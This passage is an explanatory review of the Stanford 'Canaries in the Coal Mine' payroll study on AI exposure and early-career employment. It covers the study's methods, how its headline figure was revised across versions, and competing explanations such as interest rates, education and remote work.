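# The Stanford "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study of AI and early-career employment

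## What the study measured and how its headline number changed

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to find out whether employers need fewer people for work that generative AI can do, such as producing text, computer code or images. Stanford University researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an early answer, based on payroll records, in August 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable decline. The researchers named the paper after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of gas, because they think early-career workers may be among the groups that a new technology affects well before the rest of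 the economy.

The authors revised the paper in November 2025, when they put the figure at 16%. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, revised in August 2026 with data through June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report a gap of 19%. The three percentages do not show a trend, because the authors changed what they measured between the second and third versions. They also report no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also rose, by about 4%.

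These results are descriptive. In 2025 the authors called them consistent with the hypothesis that generative AI had begun to affect entry-level employment, and warned that other factors might account for part of the pattern. They were more guarded in 2026, writing in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), that the data alone cannot establish how much of the divergence generative AI caused. The company that supplied the data was less careful when it announced the first version. The headline of ADP Research's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* (2025) makes a causal claim that the authors did not make.

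### The payroll records

ADP runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people, and the authors use part of its records. ADP's clients change from month to month, and a firm joining or leaving would look like a burst of hiring or firing, so the authors keep only firms with earnings records in every month since January 2021. Within those firms, they keep full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. The resulting ADP sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Because the set of firms is fixed, the sample leaves out start-ups and closures. It also over-represents larger firms and, compared with national surveys, exposed occupations.

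ADP's research team assigns each of the company's more than 7,000 standardized job titles to a code in the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal government's list of occupations. The team also uses the job description, industry and location to choose the code. About 30% of workers have no recorded title. In 2025 the authors dropped these workers. In 2026 they used the worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next known one, and dropped only those who had neither.

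Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as largely insensitive to this step. That description fits the direction of the result better than its size. By June 2026, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 8% from its November 2022 level without the filled-in codes and 12% with them, a fall 50% larger.

The ADP sample's main advantage is its large number of young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 250,000 and 350,000 people aged 22–25 in each month. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, reached between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages a month over the same years. Dividing that survey's respondents by age and occupation leaves few people in each group, so the monthly figures are erratic. The ADP sample largely avoids this problem, but its size doesn't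 make ADP's clients typical of American employers.

### The exposure score

ADP's records do not show who uses AI, so the authors give each occupation a score for AI exposure, an estimate of how much of its work a language model could do or speed up. Their main score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, *Science*, 2024).

Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot by itself would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if the same saving would require further software built around the model. All other tasks are unexposed. The Stanford study uses the GPT-4 β version of the measure, which is based on GPT-4's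 ratings and counts a directly exposed task as 1, an indirectly exposed task as 0.5 and an unexposed task as 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, would score (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.5.

A high score therefore means AI could save a lot of time. It does not show whether employers have adopted AI, or whether those that save time will hire fewer people or produce more with the same staff.

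The authors rank occupations by this score and divide them into exposure quintiles, with the fifth the most exposed. The table lists some of the larger occupations in each. Its last column comes from the public dashboard of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the authors' research group. The dashboard weights all occupations equally when forming quintiles, so each quintile has about the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely.

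| Exposure quintile | Some of the larger occupations in the ADP sample | Share of employment in the dashboard's sample, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First (least exposed) | Freight and stock laborers, housekeeping cleaners, construction laborers, dishwashers | 6.4% |
| Second | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards, electricians | 13.7% |
| Third | Registered nurses, retail salespersons, truck drivers, elementary school teachers | 13.9% |
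| Fourth | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| Fifth (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists | 38.3% |

Some occupation sizes in the ADP sample look odd. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the fifth quintile, ahead of customer service representatives, and taxi drivers and chauffeurs outnumber registered nurses in the third. The most likely reason is that ADP matches some job titles to occupation codes imprecisely, which would put some workers in the wrong quintile. If these errors are unrelated to hiring trends, they would tend to shrink the differences between quintiles rather than create them.

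### The 2025 headlines

The figures of 13% and 16% came from a regression. Young people in exposed occupations may be concentrated in firms that had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates. To remove that possibility the authors compared exposure quintiles inside the same firm in the same month. For each age group separately, they estimated an equation that, in simplified notation, is:

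log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y(f,q,t) is the number of workers of that age whom firm *f* employs in exposure quintile *q* in month *t*, and E stands for its expected value. The terms on the right are these:

- α(f,q) is the firm-by-quintile effect. It captures the firm's normal level of employment in each quintile, so that a bank with many tellers and a builder with few enter the comparison on equal terms.
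- β(f,t) is the firm-by-month effect, and has no connection with the exposure score of the same letter. It captures anything that raises or lowers employment in all of the firm's quintiles by the same proportion in a given month.
- γ(q,t) is the within-firm estimate. It gives the change in employment in quintile *q* since October 2022, relative to the change in the first quintile. The authors set it to zero for the first quintile and for October 2022 itself.

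Suppose a firm has 100 early-career workers in the first quintile and 100 in the fifth. If it cuts both groups to 90, the firm-by-month effect absorbs the whole change and γ is zero. If it cuts only the fifth-quintile group to 90, γ is the natural logarithm of 0.9, about −0.105, which is a fall of 10.5 log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is close to one percent when changes are small.

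The authors used a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because some firms have nobody in a given quintile in a given month and zero has no logarithm. They also restricted the estimate to firms with at least 10 workers of the relevant age in every month and a total of at least 100 in each quintile over all months, or about two a month. These filters tilt the estimate further towards large firms. The equation also doesn't control for changes that affect some quintiles and not others. If firms had hired too many people in exposed occupations after the pandemic and then adjusted, γ would include that adjustment along with any effect of AI.

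The earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used data to July 2025 and estimated that early-career employment in the fifth quintile had fallen 12 log points relative to the first, reported as 13%. The November revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), released three months later, used data to September and estimated a fall of 15 log points, reported as 16%. In both versions, the estimates for older age groups were generally much smaller and not statistically significant.

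The conversion into percentages makes both falls look slightly larger than they were. The published figures of 13% and 16% match exp(0.12) − 1, which is 12.7%, and exp(0.15) − 1, which is 16.2%, but those formulas are for a rise. A fall of 12 log points is 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11.3%, and a fall of 15 log points is 13.9%. Both 13% and 11.3% describe the same gap between the groups, the first as a share of the most exposed group's level and the second as a share of the least exposed group's. The correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later gave the August 2025 estimate as −11.7 log points with a p-value of 0.02, which implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of very roughly 2 to 22 log points.

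### The 2026 headline

In August 2026 the authors moved the regression to an appendix and led with a simpler comparison, the employment gap. This is how far employment of exposed early-career workers is below what it would have been if it had grown as fast as that of less exposed workers of the same age. The authors compared the two most exposed quintiles with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed group and grew about 10% in the less exposed group. For every 100 early-career workers in the more exposed group at the start, there were therefore 89 at the end, instead of the 110 there would have been at the other group's growth rate. The gap is 19%, because 89 is 19% below 110. The difference between the two growth rates is 21 percentage points.

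| Version | Data to | What the headline compares | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Fifth quintile with first, inside the same firm | 13% (12 log points) |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Fifth quintile with first, inside the same firm | 16% (15 log points) |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Fourth and fifth quintiles with first to third, all firms pooled | 19% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new measure because it "requires no modeling choices". It is easier to follow, and anyone can redo the division, but it still involves choices such as where to split the quintiles, which month to start from and how to treat missing job titles. It also lacks the regression's control for changes within individual firms. When a firm with many exposed young workers shrinks for reasons specific to that firm, the loss adds to the 19%, whereas the firm-by-month effect would have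 removed it. When the headline changed, the within-firm estimates had become weaker and more sensitive on the revised data.

The authors recalculated the July 2025 gap using the new measure and got 15%. On that measure, the gap widened by four percentage points over eleven months, from 15% to 19%. The earlier 13% figure used a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

Early-career employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap reflects growth in the other occupations. The gap therefore does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The figure also counts jobs held by an age group and does not follow individuals. Nearly everyone who was 22–25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, and younger people had replaced them in the count, so the total can fall without any dismissals if firms hire fewer newcomers. Across all occupations,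 early-career employment in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start, and growth in the other three made up for most of the loss.

### Access and funding

Outside researchers cannot rerun the analysis on the original records, because the data belong to ADP and the authors' agreement with the company bars publishing them. The authors offer their code on request. ADP also hides each firm's identity from the authors, so they cannot check which firms in the sample have adopted AI and compare occupations instead.

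ADP also supports the lab as a member of its Corporate Affiliate Program and sponsors a separate research project there. The authors disclose these ties in the paper, along with ADP's right to review it to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. As they describe it, that right does not extend to the paper's conclusions.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm update the public dashboard every month, and anyone can download its results by occupation. Its sample differs from the paper's. It includes firms with five years of continuous records, and that five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes and the figures may not match the published ones. At its launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. In the October 21, 2026 update, early-career employment was still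 below its November 2022 level in the two most exposed quintiles and above it in the other three.

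## The case that AI has reduced hiring of young workers

The main reason to suspect AI is the age of the workers whose employment lagged. Total employment in the ADP sample grew, but employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations fell well behind. Experienced workers in the same occupations did about as well as experienced workers elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add evidence on hiring and on how people use AI in each occupation. They did not run an experiment that gave AI to some employers and not others, so their case depends on whether AI explains this evidence better than other causes do.

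Press reports have stated the study's conclusion more strongly than the researchers did. In *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, published in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2025) presented a "significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers as an established finding. The Stanford lab's own description of the paper put "consistent with the hypothesis that" before the same phrase. Brynjolfsson was careful about the cause when he told the magazine in June 2026, "Whatever it is, it's not going away" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'It's not going away'*). The claim in that article that AI is "eliminating the on-ramp" to careers is the reporter's, not Brynjolfsson's.

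Chandar (2025), a co-author of the study, wrote in *AI and Labor Markets* that he had expected at most a minimal effect, but now thinks AI may account for a meaningful part of the slowdown in entry-level hiring. He also noted that the study is observational and said that readers who want stronger proof of causation should change their minds less than he had.

### Young and experienced workers in the same occupations

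"Canaries in the Coal Mine" measures the age pattern by comparing about 600 occupations. It calculates the percentage change in early-career employment in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026, then compares the average change in each exposure quintile with the average in the first, giving larger occupations more weight. It repeats the comparison for older workers. The preferred estimates come from a smaller panel of firms with continuous records since January 2018, because that panel also covers several years before ChatGPT.

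In that panel, early-career employment in the fifth quintile fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the first, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. The table gives the same comparison for every age group, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Age | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9* | −19.3* |
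| 26–30 | −4.8 | −7.4* |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Workers in their late twenties show a smaller decline, which is statistically significant only in the larger panel. Workers over 30 show no clear gap between the most and least exposed quintiles.

Experienced workers serve as a comparison group. If customers had wanted less software or telephone support, firms should have needed fewer experienced workers as well as fewer beginners. The comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in an occupation equally, but not causes other than AI that mainly affect beginners.

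The decline is also fairly widespread. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the occupations in the first quintile and about 30% of those in the fifth.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave examples from individual occupations. Employment of software developers aged 22–25 fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Customer service agents showed a similar split by age. The decline for young workers was smaller among marketing and sales managers, who are in the fourth quintile of AI exposure. Stock clerks, in the second quintile, showed no obvious difference by age. Among health aides, whose exposure is low, employment of young workers grew faster than that of older ones. The comparison across all occupations is better evidence than these examples, because the researchers chose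 them and because measuring developers from their peak gives the largest possible fall.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

An occupation can lose young workers because firms hire fewer or because more leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they did not work the month before, and a separation when a worker stops working at a firm. They total hires and separations over twelve months and divide each total by the number of workers in the group at the start of the year.

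Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, at all ages and exposure levels. Among early-career workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, one would expect a smaller fall in the most exposed quintile. Hiring rates had largely returned to their pre-pandemic levels by 2022, and a gap in hiring between more and less exposed young workers opened after that. The authors also checked whether more people were turning 26 or moving to occupations in other quintiles, and found little change in either.

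The separation rate counts both resignations and dismissals, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. The authors cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of this pattern without AI. About a quarter of 22–25-year-olds turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly in any occupation that stops hiring. In less exposed occupations, many workers start before 22 and enter the age group when they turn 22. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later, and the number of 22–25-year-olds in them depends more on new hiring.

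"Canaries in the Coal Mine" offers two replies. The first is that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to replace those who leave the group, which has not happened with other workers. This adds little, because a general slowdown would also push hiring below replacement among these workers first. The second, stronger reply is that a similar divergence appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where the more and less exposed groups are closer in how much they depend on new hiring. However, the sample of 18–21-year-olds is smaller, and its employment figures are more volatile.

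### Base pay

Employers who need fewer young workers might also pay them less, but the authors find that trends in inflation-adjusted base pay differed little by age or AI exposure. Average pay can be misleading, though, because if a firm stops hiring beginners, the young workers who remain have longer service and higher salaries, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" looks at pay separately for people who stayed with the same firm and for new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young hires showed no obvious relationship with exposure. All of these differences were small compared with the employment gap of about 20 percentage points.

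Flat pay is weak evidence about the cause. Firms are often slow to change salaries, and AI could raise or lower pay, depending on whether it takes over the simpler or the more expert parts of a job. A shortage of applicants would normally push pay up, and there is no general sign of that. Young software developers are a partial exception, since their pay grew faster than older developers' pay for a time.

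The payroll measure also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and equity. Some of these matter most in highly paid, AI-exposed occupations, so employers could have cut total pay there without changing the figures.

### Automating and augmenting use

The study's most direct evidence about AI comes from records of how people use it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. The paper's data came from the free and Pro versions of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025 and excluded business customers.

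An automated system, itself running on Claude, matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in the O*NET database. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The system also sorted conversations by the way the person and the model worked together:

- **Directive** (automating): the person hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document.
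- **Feedback loop** (automating): the model does the task while the person reports results back to it, for example by pasting in error messages from a program.
- **Task iteration** (augmenting): the two refine a piece of work together, such as a marketing plan.
- **Learning** (augmenting): the person asks for an explanation.
- **Validation** (augmenting): the person asks the model to check work that the person has done.

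Handa and colleagues classed 43% of use as automating and 57% as augmenting. The system could also return "none of the above". The Stanford authors use the task results to calculate the share of each occupation's conversations that is automating and the share that is augmenting. For example, if 1,000 conversations match the tasks of accountants, and 500 are automating, 350 augmenting and 150 neither, the occupation's shares are 50% and 35%. The Stanford authors assign a zero to occupations with too few conversations to appear in the data.

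If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most where people hand whole tasks to the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a regression across occupations that included the automating share, the augmenting share and the overall amount of Claude use, so each estimate holds the other two measures constant. Among workers aged 22–25, an automating share one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower. The estimate for the augmenting share was +1.6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

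The authors ran the regression on the Index's March 2025 release and again on three later releases (September 2025 to April 2026) combined. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of use. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level.

| Age | Automating, March 2025 | Augmenting, March 2025 | Automating, later releases | Augmenting, later releases |
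|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −8.4* | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | −4.1* | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8* | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4* |

The link between automating use and falling employment is strongest for the youngest workers and weakens steadily with age. Augmenting use goes with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Chandar calls this contrast striking and says the authors took it as a sign that AI itself might be behind the results. A rise in interest rates, for example, would not obviously hurt young workers more in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude than in those where people use it to check their work.

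The labels are limited evidence because they describe chats with one company's model, not employers' decisions. The people chatting may not work in the occupation the system matches them to. Handa and colleagues found many school exercises, such as geometry problems, among the directive conversations. They also could not see what people did with the answers. Someone who asks for a draft and then rewrites it elsewhere counts as automating, so the true share of augmenting use may be higher than 57%. The conversations in the March 2025 release also took place about two years after the start of the employment decline they are supposed to explain.

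Another problem with the augmenting measure is that comparing occupations with high and low augmenting shares partly means comparing those where people use Claude with those where they hardly use it. In the two least augmenting quintiles, the average occupation accounts for only 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the other three. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they dropped the occupations with the lowest use.

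The classification also changes between releases. Supervisors of office and administrative workers are an example of the most automating occupations in the March 2025 data, but of the most augmenting in the later data. With the later releases, early-career employment still falls as automating use rises, but the authors call the pattern for augmenting use "mixed". The evidence that automating use goes with fewer young workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that augmenting use protects or creates jobs. Even the link with automating use may partly reflect the kind of work involved, because the regression does not control for other features of an occupation, such as how much of it is routine office work.

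"Canaries in the Coal Mine" also groups states by their residents' use of Claude relative to the size of the labor force. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but heavy-use states are also likely to differ from the rest in their industries.

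### Codified and tacit knowledge

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" suggests that AI may affect beginners more than their senior colleagues because the two groups have different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing how to calm an angry client or when to distrust a figure. Language models learn mostly from written material, and recent graduates have had little time to acquire tacit knowledge. The November 2025 version adds that AI may let experienced staff supervise more work, and that firms may find it easier to leave junior posts unfilled than to dismiss people. Firms also have limited reason to train beginners who may take their skills to another employer.

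To test the idea, the authors scored jobs for codified and tacit knowledge. According to the main text of the 2026 paper, the scores are based on required education, work experience and training, along with O*NET data. The appendix describes a different procedure, in which a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated 7,514 ADP job titles from their descriptions. It scored each title from 1 to 10 for each kind of knowledge, in separate queries. The instructions included examples from O*NET, with mathematics, law and programming as codified knowledge and negotiation, coaching and mechanical knowledge as tacit. The authors averaged the scores within each occupation and classified it as high or low on each scale by comparing it with the average worker's score.

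Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that score high on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that score high on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the theory, but only the result for older workers remains statistically significant once the authors control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Codified scores and graduate shares overlap partly by definition, because the authors define codified knowledge as the kind that formal education teaches. Occupations with high codified scores therefore tend to employ many graduates, and codified scores vary less among occupations with similar graduate shares. As a result, the data cannot show whether early-career employment grew more slowly because AI replaces codified knowledge or because something else reduced hiring in graduate occupations.

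The test also does not match the theory. The theory is about differences in what beginners and veterans in the same occupation know, but the test uses a single pair of scores per occupation for workers of all ages.

### Technology jobs and other exposure measures

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. A change in US tax law in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money. Either could have reduced hiring of young programmers even if AI had no effect.

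Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison between the fifth and first quintiles of AI exposure excluding computer occupations and excluding technology firms, using firms with records since 2021. In the original comparison for this panel, early-career employment in the fifth quintile fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the first. The relative fall was 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms, so the technology sector explains only a small part of the result. Controls for interest-rate exposure and remote work also made little difference in their preferred panel, but a control for education halved the estimate.

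The result might also depend on the exposure score used, so the authors tried five others. One is a 2018 rating of how suitable tasks are for machine learning. Three are versions of an index that links AI to the human abilities each occupation requires: a general version, one for language and one for image generation. The fifth comes from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. On all five, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13% from its November 2022 level, close to the 12% fall on the main measure, while employment in the least exposed quintiles grew.

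The agreement between scores makes it unlikely that errors in one of them produced the decline, but it is less helpful for identifying AI as the cause. A score for image generation and a score for language give much the same answer, perhaps because both mainly separate office work from manual work. Anything else that reduced hiring of young office workers would therefore produce a similar decline whichever score was used.

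## The case that other causes explain the gap

Any of several changes unrelated to chatbots could have reduced hiring of beginners in the occupations that score high on AI exposure. Between 2020 and 2023, interest rates rose steeply, a pandemic hiring boom ended, many firms made remote work permanent, and students graduated after disrupted schooling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these explanations by adding controls to their comparison of occupations. With a control for remote work, for example, the regression compares more and less exposed occupations in which remote work is about equally common. If remote work caused the gap, the estimate should shrink towards zero. The table shows early-career employment growth in the fifth exposure quintile relative to the first, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026. Asterisks mark significance at the 5% level.

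| Control | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Remote work offered in job ads | −15.2* | −18.5* |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3* | −17.1* |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, job-ad remote work and graduates together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

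Only the education control makes a large difference. But a control accounts for another cause only as well as it measures that cause, and critics dispute several of these measures.

### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates are the most plausible cause of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. They analyzed more than 238 million US job ads from the data company Lightcast, using the same exposure score as the Stanford study. Ads for jobs in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. In their account, employment fell later because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

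They also doubt that AI could have reduced employment so quickly. Nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protection for companies, until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. This is a good argument against a large AI effect in the first year, but it has little bearing on the decline since then.

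Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the age pattern to how quickly the 22–25 group shrinks when hiring stops. In their example, employers in an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age freeze all hiring for a year and dismiss nobody. The youngest group loses a quarter of its members while older groups stay the same size, so the freeze looks like a cut aimed at beginners. Consistent with this, ads for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022.

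To explain the gap, higher interest rates would also have to hurt exposed occupations more than others. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They add that job ads also fell more for exposed occupations than for others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

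Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On this measure, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little AI exposure. Controlling for the measure changes the main estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to argue that rate rises affect workers with easily automated tasks most.

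Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of interest-rate exposure may fit office work poorly. It is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. It also has less occupational detail than the AI exposure score and does not distinguish young workers from old. The near-identical estimates are therefore weak evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

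A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. Rates could still be holding back hiring. The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, which treats AI as an unlikely cause, says they probably are, but concedes that "this is not a normal business cycle."

In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that once they control for changes within each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. A start in 2024 fits the pace of business adoption better than one in late 2022, but the evidence for it comes from within-firm estimates that weakened when the researchers later revised their data.

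Sweden offers a similar test, because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. An analysis published by ProMarket found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced job ads there.

### The decline before ChatGPT

The 2025 versions of "Canaries in the Coal Mine" reported that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models spread, but the 2026 version reports that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT's release.

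Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles from 2018. During the pandemic, early-career employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It then fell about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. Relative employment was roughly back at that level in November 2022, so almost all of the 17-point fall came after ChatGPT's release.

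"Canaries in the Coal Mine" argues that if the pandemic boom had simply been unwinding, the fall should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level. That objection is reasonable, although the fall would not necessarily have stopped there. The speed of the fall gives less support to the case for AI. The drop was 13 points between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points from then to June 2026, or about 4.7 a year. On these rounded figures, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT. One long-running cause could explain that, but so could AI taking over as the effects of the pandemic faded.

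In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use unemployment insurance claims instead of payroll records to estimate each occupation group's unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker in it is claiming benefits. Three of the five authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab that produced the payroll study. Unemployment risk is normally lower in AI-exposed occupations, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After the release, risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

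Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates explained the change. In a regression without interest rates, AI exposure had a large and highly significant association with unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed the effect of interest rates to vary with AI exposure, that association was no longer significant. This is limited evidence for interest rates, because the US policy rate is a single national series that was near zero until March 2022 and high from 2023 on. Its path resembles a simple before-and-after split at ChatGPT's release, so other things that changed in 2022 could fit the data about as well. Frank and colleagues list the end of the technology hiring boom, the tax change on software development and remote work as further possible causes, and say they cannot choose between them.

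Unemployment claims are also a poor measure of the drop in hiring of beginners that the Stanford study finds, because they record people who have lost jobs, and many new graduates cannot claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. Recent graduates also entered well-paid jobs at lower rates, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general.

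Their results on pay and coursework are mixed. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was more exposed to AI earned more, but about 70% of that premium then disappeared, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for their work. The salaries are estimates from a model, not records of actual pay. But graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks found work slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain if AI had made their skills redundant.

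### Education

A weak market for graduates would also explain why controlling for education reduces the estimated gap so much. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers with a college degree in each occupation, the estimate shrinks from −17.9 to −9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to −8.0 points, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original estimate.

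An occupation's share of college graduates could be a proxy for a cause other than AI. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, firms would hire fewer of them, and occupations with many graduates would lose young workers whether or not AI could do the work. Controlling for college share would then correctly remove that loss from the estimated effect of AI.

But controlling for college share could remove part of AI's effect. If AI can write the routine reports that firms used to give new graduates, firms will hire fewer people into graduate occupations. The occupations with the most graduates will still lose the most young workers, but AI will be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range, from about −9 to −18 points.

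AI exposure and education overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in the data. No occupation in the least-exposed quintile has a college share above 35%, so there are no graduate occupations in that group to compare with the most exposed ones.

The authors also looked separately at occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Employment of young workers in these occupations grew overall but fell in the most exposed ones, and workers up to age 30 showed a similar split. A weak graduate market alone can't explain this difference. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, however, employment of young workers fell overall and AI exposure made much less difference. Frank and colleagues think a generally poor market for new graduates would produce the smaller estimate found when controlling for education.

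### Remote work

Most jobs that AI can help with involve a computer, and people can often do those jobs from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure may be measuring the effects of remote work. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the occupations identically.

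They think remote work makes beginners less valuable to employers because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance. In simplified form, their model gives the value of a junior worker to a firm as:

V(J) = (output − supervision − wage + λ × V(S)) / (r + λ + δ)

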